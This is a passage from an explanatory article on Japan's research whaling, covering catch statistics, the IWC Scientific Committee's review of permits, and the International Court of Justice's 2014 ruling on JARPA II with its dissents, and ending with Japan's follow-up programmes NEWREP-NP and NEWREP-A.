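Catches stayed close to the top of that range. The IWC's *Total Catches*, a table of every reported catch since the moratorium, lists between 438 and 452 whales for nine of the ten seasons from 1995/96 to 2004/05, when the upper limit was 440. The table includes whales that crews killed but lost, which may explain the few above the limit. A commercial fleet filling a quota would have produced much the same figures, but they do not prove that this fleet was doing so, because statisticians also prefer larger samples.

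Australia later told the International Court of Justice that the research was a "guise" for commercial whaling. It cited a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the aim was to ensure that whaling could "continue in some form or another". In 1984, a study group set up by the Japanese government recommended scientific whaling as a way to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean. Japan said that Australia had taken these statements out of context.

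The programme was a poor way to make a profit. Clapham and colleagues, who opposed the hunt, wrote that the Japanese public had lost its taste for whale meat and that unsold stocks were piling up in cold storage. They thought that the industry would probably die without government support, and that Japan was defending its whaling partly to protect its access to fisheries around the world. If they were right, a ban on selling the meat would have made the programme more expensive without removing the main reason for it.

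### Catches under permit

Governments used Article VIII sparingly before the moratorium. Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and South Africa all licensed some research whaling. *Further Scrutiny of Scientific Whaling*, a letter to *Science* by Brownell, Tillman and colleagues (2000), puts the catches of these early programmes in the low hundreds at most and notes that they did not last long. Japan took 840 whales under its permits between 1954 and 1986, according to Clapham and colleagues. The other totals below are sums of the seasonal figures in the IWC's table.

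| Country | Period | Whales killed under permit |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, before the moratorium | 1954–1986 | 840 |
| Japan, Antarctic (JARPA) | 1987/88–2004/05 | 6,816 |
| Japan, Antarctic (second phase, JARPA II) | 2005/06–2013/14 | 3,911 |
| Japan, North Pacific | 1994–2013 | 4,391 |
| South Korea | 1986 | 69 |
| Iceland | 1986–1989 | 362 |
| Norway | 1988–1994 | 289 |
| Iceland, after rejoining the IWC | 2003–2007 | 200 |

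Japan's average research catch rose from about 25 whales a year before the moratorium to about 560 a year afterwards. After the moratorium it caught 15,118 whales for research, about 16 times as many as the other three countries combined.

Iceland's research whaling also came under suspicion. Iceland was bound by the moratorium because it had not objected to it, but it began killing fin and sei whales under permit in 1986. That year the commission passed a resolution recommending that countries use the products of research whaling mainly at home. Brownell and colleagues found that Japan nevertheless imported 4,036 tonnes of research whale meat from Iceland between 1987 and 1991. The commission asked Iceland to reconsider its catches in 1987 and again in 1989, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by campaign groups. Iceland then stopped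 the catches, and it left the commission in 1992.

Norway needed research permits less because it kept its objection to the moratorium. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and its research catches ended the following year. Japan had given up its objection, so it could hunt in the Antarctic only by classifying the hunt as research.

### Japan's case for more data

Japan based its justification on the wording of the moratorium. Paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule requires the commission to review the ban on the best scientific advice and to make a comprehensive assessment of its effects on whale stocks. Japan argued that governments had justified the ban by saying they knew too little about the stocks to manage hunting, so it was best to start collecting the missing data as soon as possible. Japan openly hoped the results would allow commercial whaling to resume, and it considered this a legitimate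 aim for a research programme.

The moratorium had also cut off a source of data. The treaties of 1931 and 1937 required whalers to record biological data from every whale they took. Once commercial hunting stopped, scientists could no longer get ear plugs, which they use to estimate a whale's age, from the industry. This is a reasonable explanation for some increase in permit catches after 1986, but it does not establish how many whales the research needed.

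Japan also pointed to how its ships chose whales. A commercial whaler looks for the largest animals where they are most plentiful. Japan said its ships under JARPA II, the programme that followed JARPA, followed tracks set in advance, including through areas with few whales. They took any lone whale of a target species within three nautical miles of the track, or two at random from a school.

JARPA was originally meant to estimate figures such as the natural mortality rate, the chance that a whale dies of natural causes in a given year. The commission's method for setting catch limits, the New Management Procedure, depended on such figures. Australia argued that Japan could never have measured natural mortality well enough, and that there was no reason to measure it after 1994, when the commission agreed to replace the method with the Revised Management Procedure. The new method allows for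 uncertainty about the number of whales and, in Australia's view, does not need the data that JARPA got by killing whales. Japan replied that applying the new method still took "a huge amount of scientific data".

Japan raised its catch the year after the commission agreed on the new method. Between 1995 and 1997 it also added two research aims, which were to study the effects of environmental change on whales and to work out how the minke population divides into separate stocks. Marc Mangel, a biologist who had testified for Australia, describes these additions in *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice* (2016). Researchers often revise their aims during a long project, but when the people running a programme add new reasons to kill whales as the old ones weaken, it is hard to tell whether they decided on the catch first and looked for reasons afterwards.

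Killing whales did not fill the largest gap in the data, which was how many whales there were. In 1990 the commission's Scientific Committee accepted an estimate of 760,000 Antarctic minke whales, based on surveys around the continent. Clapham and colleagues report that some analyses of later surveys put the number up to 65 per cent lower, and that in 2000 the committee agreed its 1990 estimate was no longer appropriate.

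Japan could fairly complain that better data would not have been enough to end the moratorium. The commission had accepted the scientific part of the new procedure but would not use it until members agreed on a system for monitoring whalers, which they never did. Many opponents distrusted whaling nations' records because the Soviet Union had secretly killed well over 100,000 whales between 1947 and 1973. But this complaint also weakens Japan's justification. If the main obstacle was a dispute over monitoring, killing several hundred more whales a year for research would not have resolved it.

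### How the committee reviewed permits

The Scientific Committee has reviewed proposed permits before they are issued since 1979, when the commission adopted paragraph 30 of the Schedule. A proposal must state the aims of the research; the number, sex, size and stock of the whales; the likely effect on conservation; and the opportunities for foreign scientists to take part.

Most of the committee's members are scientists nominated by governments. From the mid-1980s it judged proposals against guidelines that the commission had issued or endorsed. Under Annex Y, the guidelines in force when Japan proposed JARPA II, the committee considered whether a programme would help manage stocks or assess the moratorium, or would meet "other critically important research needs". Almost any serious question about whales could meet that last criterion. In 2008 the commission endorsed a replacement, Annex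 P, under which governments are asked to explain why existing data or non-lethal methods would be insufficient. It provides for the review of both new and ongoing programmes.

The commission also passed resolutions about permits, but these were only recommendations. A 1986 resolution, adopted by consensus, recommended that governments consider whether they could get the same results without killing whales. A 1995 resolution, which not every member supported, said that killing should be allowed only in exceptional circumstances, for critically important questions that scientists could not answer in any other way. Japan accepted that it had to give the resolutions due consideration, but it continued whaling.

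### Why the review did not stop the hunt

The committee could not block a permit, so a government could listen to its comments and then issue the permit unchanged. Japan submitted its plan for JARPA II in advance, and the court later found that Japan had met the requirements of paragraph 30.

The committee had no veto. It could still embarrass a government by condemning its plan, but its members rarely agreed on permits. When they were divided, the committee's report generally gave the opinions on each side instead of adopting the majority view. This practice suits a scientific body, since a vote cannot settle a question of fact. But it allowed scientists who supported a programme to prevent the committee from formally rejecting it, and Japan nominated some of the members.

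The committee could correct particular claims. In 2006 it agreed that humpback populations could not grow by more than 10.6 per cent a year, while the Japanese institute was telling the public on its website that humpback and fin whales were increasing by 14 to 16 per cent. But no permit depended on that finding. Nick Gales, chief scientist of the Australian Antarctic Program and another of Australia's witnesses, says in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* that when the question was whether a hunt should go ahead, people often dismissed scientific criticism as political or a matter of opinion, which made many scientists reluctant to take sides. Critics also complained that Japan gave them summaries of its data but withheld the raw figures they needed to check its conclusions.

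Japan's timetable further weakened the review. JARPA was due to end with the 2004/05 season, after which Japan was to consider whether more research was necessary. In January 2005 Japan reviewed the results at its own meeting, outside the commission. Two months later it submitted the plan for JARPA II, which more than doubled the minke target to 850 a year, close to the 825 Japan had first proposed in 1987. The Scientific Committee did not hold its final review of JARPA until December 2006.

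When the committee considered the new plan in mid-2005, 63 members declined to take part in the review. They objected that they could not properly judge a second phase before the committee had assessed the first. Clapham and colleagues say the 63 represented more than half of the national delegations present.

The protest showed how little confidence many of the committee's scientists had in the process, but it didn't delay the hunt. The remaining members completed the review, and Japan issued the first permits that November. Japan could have continued its long series of annual measurements by keeping to about 400 whales a year until the committee had finished reviewing JARPA. Instead, its ships killed 856 minke whales and 10 fin whales in the first season of JARPA II.

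When the committee did assess JARPA, Australia and Japan disagreed about the outcome. Australia said the committee had been unable to conclude that the programme had met any of its aims. Japan answered that further work on the data had led the committee to accept an estimate of natural mortality in 2010. The court later declined to settle the disagreement.

Pressure from outside the commission had not worked either. In April 1988 President Ronald Reagan imposed sanctions on Japan's fishing rights in American waters because of its permit whaling, but Japan's allocation there was already zero. Australia spent nearly 25 years trying to persuade Japan through diplomacy, according to Mangel, before it challenged JARPA II at the International Court of Justice in May 2010.

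## What did the International Court of Justice decide in 2014, and by what test?

On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled, by twelve votes to four, that Japan's permits for JARPA II fell outside Article VIII. The judges accepted that Japan was doing scientific research in the Antarctic, but held that the killing was not "for purposes of" research because Japan had not shown that the research required killing as many whales as the permits allowed.

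The court first considered Japan's objection to its jurisdiction. Australia had accepted the court's authority except in disputes about maritime boundaries and about exploiting areas where a boundary was unsettled. Japan argued that this exception covered the case because part of the hunt took place in or near waters that Australia claims off Antarctica. The judges unanimously rejected the objection because a boundary dispute requires overlapping claims, and Japan claims no waters there.

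At the hearings in June and July 2013, Australia called two scientists to give evidence, Marc Mangel and Nick Gales, and Japan called one, Lars Walløe, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals. The judges did not hear directly from any of the Japanese scientists who had designed JARPA II.

### The two-step test

The parties disagreed about how closely a court should examine a government's decision to issue a permit. Japan at first wanted the judges to intervene only if a decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Australia wanted them to look at how Japan had designed and run the programme and what it had produced. Near the end of the hearings, Japan moved towards Australia's position and accepted that a decision had to be "objectively reasonable", supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific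 evidence.

The court set out its own two-part test in paragraph 67 of the judgment. The first question is whether the programme involves scientific research. The second is whether its use of lethal methods, both as planned and as carried out, is "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". A programme has to pass both parts because the court read "scientific research" and "for purposes of" as separate requirements.

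The second step compares a government's methods with its declared aims. The judges did not ask whether Japan's aims were important, or whether a different plan would have achieved them better. A government could exploit this by declaring ambitious aims to justify a large catch. The court reduced that risk by checking whether Japan was really pursuing its declared aims, and many of the findings against Japan came from that check.

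Paragraph 88 lists seven elements that a court may consider at the second step:

- decisions about the use of lethal methods
- the scale of the lethal sampling
- the method of choosing sample sizes
- the difference between the target sample and the actual catch
- the programme's time frame
- its scientific output
- the degree to which it coordinates with related research projects

The court gave these elements no weights and did not say how many a programme could fail.

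The court expected Japan to explain the numbers and give the objective basis for them, because a government that issues a permit has already decided that the killing is for research. This was also practical, since Japan's officials and scientists knew why they had chosen each figure, while Australia had to work mostly from the published plan. Wherever Japan could not explain a choice, the court counted that against it.

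### Why the court did not define science

Australia asked the court to adopt a definition of scientific research based mainly on Mangel's evidence. The definition required research to have defined, achievable questions that matter for managing whale stocks and to use appropriate methods, killing animals only when nothing else would answer the question. Other scientists had to review the research, and it could not harm the stock.

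The judges considered each criterion but made none of them a legal requirement. The experts on both sides agreed that research should start from particular questions, but not on how specific a hypothesis had to be. The whaling commission's resolutions did not limit killing to cases where no other method would work. Many of them had passed without Japan's support, and those adopted by consensus only asked governments to consider alternatives to killing. Peer review is common practice among scientists, but the convention instead has the Scientific Committee comment on proposals. Everyone agreed that research must not harm the stock, and Australia did not claim that JARPA II would.

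The court concluded that Mangel had described well-conceived research, which is not necessarily what the treaty means by research, and it offered no definition of its own. This was sensible, because Article VIII does not limit permits to good science. If it did, a court would have to judge the quality of research before deciding whether it was lawful, and a government with a weak but sincere project would break the treaty.

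Without a definition of scientific research, the first step of the test was easy to pass. JARPA II's research objectives fitted the commission's guidelines, and scientists collected and analysed data systematically. The court therefore called the activities scientific research "broadly" and moved on to the second step.

Mangel's evidence had more influence there. He testified that Japan's plan asserted the need to kill whales without demonstrating it, and that Japan gave a range of possible sample sizes and then picked one without explaining why. He also said that a smaller catch of minke whales could give nearly the same accuracy. The court noted that Japan did not refute this last point.

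### Why officials' motives did not decide the case

Australia also argued that a government with aims beyond science, such as protecting jobs or maintaining a whaling fleet, was not whaling for research. The court disagreed, because states often pursue several goals with one policy and its test does not depend on the intentions of individual officials. Japan's hope that its data would help to reopen commercial whaling therefore did not by itself put its whaling outside the research exemption.

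But such goals cannot add to the number of whales killed. The court held that the research objectives "alone must be sufficient to justify the programme". Likewise, Japan could spend the proceeds from selling the meat on research, but it could not kill extra whales to raise those funds.

This approach avoids some hard questions of fact. Ministers, fisheries officials and scientists may all want the same programme for different reasons, and none of them has to record those reasons truthfully. Sample sizes and catch records are easier to test. The approach also spares a court from accusing a government of lying.

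The judges still took account of what officials had said. Japan had argued that commercial whalers take only valuable species, whereas researchers also take less valuable ones. The court rejected this distinction, citing the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who told a parliamentary committee in October 2012 that minke meat was "prized" for its flavour and aroma when eaten raw, and that the Antarctic programme was necessary for a stable supply of it. The court did not treat his statement as proof of the programme's purpose. But it also found that weaknesses in Japan's case supported the view that "strictly scientific considerations" had not determined the sample sizes or the launch date. The dissenting judges objected to this finding, which comes close to one about motive.

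### How Japan arrived at 850 minke whales

Japan declared four objectives for JARPA II: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, study how the whale stocks were divided and their boundaries shifted, and improve the rules for managing minke whales. One idea behind the second objective was that earlier whalers had killed so many large whales that they left a surplus of krill, the small crustaceans that several whale species eat. Minke whales may have multiplied as a result, and might now decline as humpback and fin whales recover.

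Japan said that these objectives, especially the work on the ecosystem and competition between species, required the new annual targets of 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10 per cent), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. JARPA had set no target for fin or humpback whales.

The court found that JARPA and JARPA II overlapped considerably. Both concentrated on minke whales and relied on dead animals for data on age, pregnancy, diet and blubber. Japan itself said that the methods were "basically the same", and that it had not waited for the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA because it wanted to avoid a gap in the data. The court noted that Japan had not explained why JARPA's maximum of 440 minke whales would not have been enough for the first two seasons of JARPA II, which were a feasibility study. Japan killed 853 in the first season alone by the court's count (856 in the IWC's table).

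Japan's researchers chose the sample sizes in five steps. They listed what they wanted to measure, decided how to get the data, and calculated how many whales they would need under various assumptions. Then they picked a sample size or range for each measurement, and finally an overall size for each species. Australia accepted the formula used in the third step. The dispute was mainly about the choices in the last two.

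The pregnancy rate shows how much those choices mattered. Suppose that 90 per cent of mature female minke whales are pregnant at the start of the study, and the researchers want to detect a steady fall in that rate. Japan's plan gave these yearly samples:

| Yearly fall to detect | Whales a year in a 6-year study | Whales a year in a 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
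| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 2.5% | 210 | 27 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Doubling the length of the study from six years to twelve cuts the yearly sample to about an eighth. A steady fall produces about twice the change over twelve years as over six, and detecting a change twice as large takes about a quarter as many whales. Spreading that total over twice as many years halves the yearly number again. For a yearly fall of 1.5 per cent, the six-year study would require killing 3,978 whales in all and the twelve-year study 1,044.

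The sample size also depends on the size of the change to be detected. Over six years, detecting a fall of 2 per cent a year would require 348 whales a year, and detecting a fall of 1 per cent would require 1,617. Japan's researchers chose six years and a fall of between 1 and 1.5 per cent, which gave a range of 663 to 1,617 whales a year.

A manager who wants early warning of a decline has good reason to prefer a short, sensitive study, and the court said it could not decide which values were scientifically better. It looked for the reasons behind the choices and found very few. The researchers used six measurements to set the overall sample size, including blubber thickness, contaminant levels and age at sexual maturity. Age at maturity was the only one for which the plan gave much explanation of the change they wanted to detect. Yet the choices for the different measurements consistently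 led to a total of about 850 whales.

Australia argued that Japan had started from a sample of 850 whales and "retro-fitted" the statistics. The court found that the missing explanations supported this theory, but said that poor transparency did not prove that the decisions lacked a scientific justification. Scientists sometimes start from the sample size they can manage and calculate the smallest change it could detect. Japan might have defended its figure more easily if it had presented it this way and explained what limited the sample.

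Japan gave three explanations for the six-year period. In its written case, it said that crews visited each research area only every other season, so six years gave three data points, the minimum for a reliable trend. At the hearings it first said the period matched the Scientific Committee's six-yearly review of JARPA II, then withdrew that explanation and said it matched the review period for the Revised Management Procedure, the commission's method for setting catch limits. Walløe also gave this last reason but called the period "arbitrary". The court objected that the plan did not explain the choice and that Japan's later explanations were inconsistent, though it did not find six years itself unreasonable.

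Walløe weakened Japan's case on other points too. He thought the minke sample was "of the right magnitude", but the court did not receive the calculations behind that view. He conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. He also had the impression that the need for funds had influenced those sizes, though he did not object to this.

### Too few fin and humpback whales

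For fin and humpback whales, Japan's researchers used a twelve-year period instead of six. They said that six years would have required large samples, and they described the longer period as precautionary. At the hearings, Japan added that the commission was not yet considering how to apply its catch-limit procedure to these two species.

A longer study is a reasonable way to kill fewer large whales. But Japan justified the minke sample by the need to study competition among all three species, and it planned to review the programme every six years. After six years it would have had usable results for only one of the three, so it could not have learned much from a review about how they compete.

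Japan's target of 50 whales of each species a year would have been too small even over twelve years. According to the plan, detecting a particular change in the age at which these whales mature would take at least 131 of each species a year. Japan's researchers may have decided to accept less accurate results or to look only for larger changes, but Japan never said so.

Walløe called the fin whale project "not very well conceived" for other reasons. Most of the fin whales lived north of the research area. The factory ship could handle only the smaller ones, so the crew could not take a random sample.

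These faults greatly weakened Japan's justification for doubling its minke catch to 850 whales. Japan had said it needed the larger sample mainly to study the ecosystem and competition between species, but that work also required data on fin and humpback whales that the programme might not produce. The court therefore criticised Japan both for planning to kill too few fin and humpback whales and for not justifying the number of minke whales.

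### What the ships actually caught

After the first season, Japan never reached its minke target. The fleet killed 505 minke whales in 2006–07 and 551 in 2007–08, then 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. The average was about 450 a year. Over the first seven seasons, the fleet killed 18 fin whales, ten of them in the first year, and no humpbacks.

Japan gave several reasons for catching fewer whales than planned. The chair of the whaling commission had asked it not to take humpbacks, and it had agreed. The main ship, the *Nisshin Maru*, could not haul large fin whales aboard and had a fire in 2006–07. Activists from the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society had rammed ships and thrown bottles of acid. Australia replied that the catch had fallen because Japanese consumers wanted less whale meat.

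The court thought sabotage could have reduced some catches, but noted that the fleet had already fallen far short of its target in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. It did not settle on a single cause, and focused more on how Japan responded to the shortfall. Japan had left its objectives and targets unchanged, and it kept issuing permits for 50 humpbacks a year even though it had decided not to kill any.

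Japan then argued that the smaller catches did not ruin the research, because it could run the study for longer or accept less accurate results. It could also use data from fin and humpback whales that its researchers had not killed. These were sensible answers to the claim that the programme had failed, but they weakened the case for the original targets. If a smaller catch over a longer period would give useful results, Japan had to explain why it had asked for 850 minke whales. It was also hard to see why the plan called for killing 50 humpbacks a year if researchers could model competition between species with data from living ones.

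### Alternatives, money and results

The court did not object to lethal sampling in itself, since both sides agreed that researchers had to kill a whale to examine its organs or stomach contents. The experts disagreed about the value of these data, and the judges left that question to scientists.

The court expected Japan to have considered whether nonlethal methods could reduce the number of whales killed. Japan had accepted a duty to take account of the commission's recommendations on this, and its claim to kill no more whales than necessary implied that it had checked. During the hearings a judge asked what analysis Japan had done before setting its annual targets. Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from 1997 in which the Scientific Committee summarised its members' opposing views about studying stock structure. The other was an unpublished paper about the earlier programme,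 dated 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied the alternatives, either when it set the targets or later.

In the 2007 paper, Japan also described whale research as costly and said that lethal methods "which could recover the cost" were therefore more desirable, but it included no comparison of costs. The court took this as a sign that Japan preferred to kill whales because the meat paid for the research. Such a preference would not have made a well-justified sample unlawful, but Japan had little other evidence to explain the size of its sample.

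JARPA II had no end date. Japan said that monitoring an ecosystem was a continuing task, as it is in many long-term studies. Australia saw this as a plan to keep the fleet working until the moratorium ended, and argued that nobody could judge whether an open-ended programme had met its aims. The court made the milder criticism that a time frame "with intermediary targets" would have been more appropriate.

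By the time of the hearings, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. Japan also cited three conference presentations and eight papers submitted to the Scientific Committee, six of which were cruise reports. Japan argued that it was too early to judge the output, and long studies do often publish late. But the first six-year phase, which the researchers had designed to produce useful results on minke whales, had ended in 2011.

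Gales testified that JARPA II operated "in complete isolation" from other research on the Antarctic ecosystem. Walløe answered that the dispute over killing whales made international cooperation difficult. That reasonably explains the lack of foreign partners, but not why the evidence of work with other Japanese institutions related only to the earlier programme.

### Can a programme be research if the killing is not?

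Four judges, Hisashi Owada, Ronny Abraham, Mohamed Bennouna and Abdulqawi Yusuf, dissented because they thought the court had reviewed the wrong thing or demanded too much of Japan. Their most serious charge was that the ruling contradicts itself. Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, called it "paradoxical" to accept that Japan was doing scientific research and then hold that the permits were not for purposes of research. On that view, he wrote, Japan must have done research by accident. He added that the court could hardly identify activities done for the purpose of research without first defining research. Owada found the distinction so artificial that it lost "any sense of reality", according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the opinions.

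Yusuf also pointed to signs that the work was useful. In 2012 the Scientific Committee recommended using data from both Japanese programmes in its models of the minke population. The committee also reviewed JARPA II's reports and drew on its studies of living humpback and blue whales. Yusuf doubted that the committee would have done so if the programme had not been for research.

The court held that the killing itself, and not just the programme around it, must serve research. This fits the wording of Article VIII, which exempts the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Suppose a hospital takes a litre of blood from each volunteer for a study that needs a tenth of that, and sells the rest. The study may be real and its results useful, but the hospital did not need the other nine-tenths for it. Likewise, scientists can analyse every whale a fleet brings in without having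 needed all of them. Before the moratorium, biologists used ear plugs and other data from commercial catches, but that did not make those catches scientific whaling.

That answers the claim that the ruling is contradictory, but the dissenters had another argument that is harder to answer. People often do real research badly. A researcher who uses too many animals because of a careless calculation is still using them for research, in the ordinary sense of the words. Owada conceded that JARPA II may have been "far from being perfect", but said that defects alone did not make it something other than research. Abraham argued that "for purposes of" necessarily refers to what a state is trying to achieve, so a mismatch between means and ends cannot settle the question.

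The court's best reply to this is Japan's conduct after 2005. A research team that had made a mistake would probably have revised its plan when the humpback work stopped, when it caught only a handful of fin whales and when the minke catch fell to an eighth of the target. Japan kept the same objectives and the same numbers in every annual permit. That makes it hard to believe that the needs of the research set the number of whales in the permits, though it does not prove another purpose, since governments also leave plans unchanged through inertia or to avoid reopening a political dispute.

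The hospital example raises another difficulty. If the objection is to the excess, some smaller catch should have been lawful, but the court ruled that the JARPA II permits as a whole fell outside Article VIII. One answer is that each permit authorised the entire catch, and Japan had not offered the court a smaller programme to approve. Even so, the court set out what a government must explain but never said how many whales would have been reasonable, and Yusuf complained that the judgment contained no method for working this out.

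### Were the judges acting as scientists?

All four dissenters thought that the court had taken on work that the convention gives to others. Owada said a court of law was not qualified to judge research design. Abraham accused the majority of behaving like a scientific committee, and Bennouna regretted its detailed analysis of sample sizes, with tables and graphics. Yusuf thought the court should have asked legal questions, such as whether Japan had submitted its plan for review, reported its results and followed the commission's guidelines. He thought Japan had done all three.

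Yusuf argued that the Scientific Committee was capable of reviewing research permits. In 1987 it had asked the commission to urge South Korea to hold back a permit until it could show that the catch was useful and would not deplete the stock further. In 1990 it criticised a Soviet proposal as unlikely to produce essential information. It made no such recommendation against JARPA II, although 63 of its 195 members declined to take part in the review. South Korea recorded no research catches after 1986, so the committee's criticism may have had some effect. But the committee could not bind any government, and Japan had much more at stake than South Korea did.

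The majority replied that it was not judging the merit of the science. Kenneth Keith, a New Zealand judge who voted with the majority, wrote in a separate declaration that the court asks whether a programme is justifiable, not whether it is justified. By justifiable he meant that coherent scientific reasoning supports the decision to permit it. He found no sign that the Japanese authorities had seriously considered non-lethal methods, the sample sizes or the gap between targets and catches.

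Most of the important findings support his description. A judge can see without training in whale biology that 50 is less than 131, that a party has withdrawn an explanation, or that a study of alternatives does not exist. The judges' finding that the output was limited, which relied on counting papers, is weaker because the right pace of publication depends on the field and the project. They could have reached the same conclusion without it.

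### Who had to prove the case

Keith's formula is very close to one that Owada accepted. Owada traced the phrase "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" to a World Trade Organization ruling in a dispute over hormones, where the appeal judges had said that a panel should check whether a government's scientific assessment had proper support, but should not make its own. Owada thought that the court had borrowed this cautious standard and then made its own assessment anyway. Respectable opinion among whale specialists would have satisfied his version of the test, even if most specialists disagreed with it.

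The two judges reached opposite results mainly because they disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Owada strongly presumed that Japan had issued the permits in good faith and after careful thought, and he wanted Australia to produce credible evidence that the programme was unreasonable. Abraham also thought that the court had presumed against Japan. In his view, it had found only doubts, which were not enough to deny the programme's scientific character. He would have upheld the permits unless the methods were manifestly unsuited to the aims or the samples manifestly excessive. Bennouna likewise asked whether a series of concerns could justify a ruling against Japan.

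Japan would have had a much better chance under their approach. The court admitted that the minke sample might have had a scientific justification that Japan had failed to give. If Australia had been required to show that no such justification existed, it would have had to reconstruct calculations that Japan held. Australia could still have shown the flaws in the fin and humpback samples from Japan's own plan, but a judge could have dismissed them as defects in one part of a sincere programme.

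There is still a good case for the majority's rule. Japan had made the decision and claimed an exemption based on it, so asking for its reasons was not an accusation of bad faith. The dissenters' rule would also reward a government for writing down as little as possible. But the majority's rule cannot distinguish a state that has no good reasons from one that has kept poor records.

The majority did not accuse Japan of bad faith, and its test did not require it to. Yusuf believed the ruling implied bad faith anyway, because the judges treated Japan's whaling as a breach of the rules on commercial whaling. A government that has spent years insisting on its scientific purpose is unlikely to see much difference between such a ruling and an accusation of bad faith.

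Yusuf also thought the court should have considered whether lethal research had become an anomaly within the convention, which had moved since 1946 from regulating whaling towards conserving whales. Asking that question could have been worse for Japan, but he did not answer it himself. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, who voted with the majority, read Article VIII as a narrow exception and thought that governments issuing permits should take account of the commission's resolutions on what counts as research. The court read the clause neither narrowly nor broadly, which left lethal research lawful in principle.

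### The breaches and the remedy

Once the permits fell outside Article VIII, the ordinary rules applied. The court found by the same majority of twelve to four that Japan had broken three of them:

- Japan had issued permits above the moratorium's zero limit every year since 2005.
- A separate moratorium bans factory ships from taking whales other than minkes, so Japan broke it in the seasons when it killed fin whales.
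- The Southern Ocean Sanctuary is closed to commercial whaling. Japan had objected to the sanctuary as far as minke whales were concerned, so this breach also depended on the fin whales.

The court found these breaches without deciding whether JARPA II was commercial. Bennouna and Yusuf thought this was a plain error, because two of the three rules refer only to commercial whaling. Bennouna added that Japan did not run the programme for profit. The majority answered that the convention recognises research whaling and aboriginal subsistence whaling, and that its bans cover all other whaling. Otherwise a government could escape all the rules with a hunt that was neither scientific nor commercial. That is a persuasive reading of the treaty as a whole, though it leaves the word "commercial" with little meaning. It also let the court avoid settling Australia's claim that the research was a disguise.

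Australia lost one claim, that Japan had failed to submit its permits properly for review by the Scientific Committee. The court found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met this requirement by submitting its plan in 2005 and did not need to resubmit an unchanged programme each year. But it remarked that Japan would have shown cooperation with the committee by revising the plan for review once the catches had departed so far from it.

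The court ordered Japan to revoke all existing permits for JARPA II and to grant no more under that programme. Australia had also asked for an order against any future permit that was not for scientific research. The judges declined because the convention already imposes that duty on every member. They said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning when it considered new permits. Japan therefore remained free to propose another programme under Article VIII.

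## What did Japan do after the ruling?

Japan said at once that it would comply with the judgment. It cancelled JARPA II, and in the 2014/15 season its ships killed no whales in the Antarctic, for the first time since the research programme began in 1987. But on 18 April 2014, less than three weeks after the ruling, the agriculture minister announced that Japan would prepare a new research whaling programme through an "internationally open and highly transparent process". The government still aimed to collect data that would help commercial whaling resume.

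### The North Pacific programme

Australia had challenged only the Antarctic hunt, so the court's order did not cover JARPN II, Japan's research programme in the north-west Pacific. The judges' reasoning still raised doubts about that programme, and Japan cut its yearly target from 380 whales to about 210.

In 2017 Japan replaced the reduced programme with a twelve-year one called NEWREP-NP. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran Japan's research whaling, says the new programme took account of the seven elements listed in the judgment. The programme's main purpose was to help set catch limits for minke whales near the Japanese coast and for sei whales, a larger species, further out. Japan allowed itself 174 minke and 134 sei whales a year, nearly 50% more than under the reduced programme. A government could therefore use the court's list to defend a larger catch as well as a smaller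 one, provided it explained its figures.

### How the new Antarctic plan answered the court

In November 2014 Japan sent the whaling commission a draft of its new Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A. The draft proposed killing 333 minke whales a year for twelve years, or 3,996 in all. The final version, the Government of Japan's *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean*, addresses each of the court's seven elements.

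| Element | The court's criticism of JARPA II | Japan's answer in NEWREP-A |
|---|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Hardly any study of alternatives | A review of alternatives, and trials of biopsies, satellite tags and DNA tests |
| Scale of the killing | Unexplained rise to 850 minke whales, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback | 333 minke whales and no other species |
| Choice of sample size | Little reasoning behind the choices | A published calculation based on one measurement |
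| Targets and actual catches | Targets unchanged when catches fell | A backup plan for lost time, areas or whales |
| Time frame | No end date | Twelve years, with a review after six |
| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers | More papers in journals and wider access to data |
| Work with other researchers | Little evidence of it | Krill research with the commission that manages Antarctic fisheries, and links with Japanese institutes |

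Some of these answers were only promises, such as the one to publish more, but Japan did change the sample size. It based the new size on the age at which minke whales become sexually mature. Whales that find less food tend to mature later, which leaves fewer breeding females and slows population growth. Japan wanted to use this measurement and other age data in a computer model for judging how many whales people could safely catch.

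The researchers ran simulations to find how many whales they would need to detect a change in the age at maturity over twelve years. They calculated that a sample of 333 a year would give them a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 years per year, or 1.2 years over the whole programme, and a chance close to 80 per cent of detecting a rise of 0.075 years per year. Anyone could now check the figure of 333 and dispute the assumptions behind it, which the judges had been unable to do with the 850 whales of JARPA II.

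Japan said it had to kill the whales to learn their ages, which scientists find by counting the layers that build up with age in a whale's earplug. The main alternative was to estimate age from chemical changes in the DNA of skin collected with a biopsy dart. Scientists had done this with humpback whales, with a typical error of about three years. Japan argued that this was too imprecise for its model and that the method would need recalibrating for minke whales.

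The programme's other main aim was to model the Antarctic ecosystem. Japan admitted that it could not yet calculate a sample size for this work, so it planned to use data from the 333 whales it was killing to study age. This was more candid than its earlier approach of using ecosystem research to justify doubling the catch.

### What the reviewers concluded in 2015

A panel of ten experts met in Tokyo in February 2015 to review the draft. Three of them had never taken part in the Scientific Committee's work. The panel agreed that both aims were important and that the catch was very unlikely to harm the minke population. But it concluded that the proposal "did not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to the committee's 2015 report to the International Whaling Commission.

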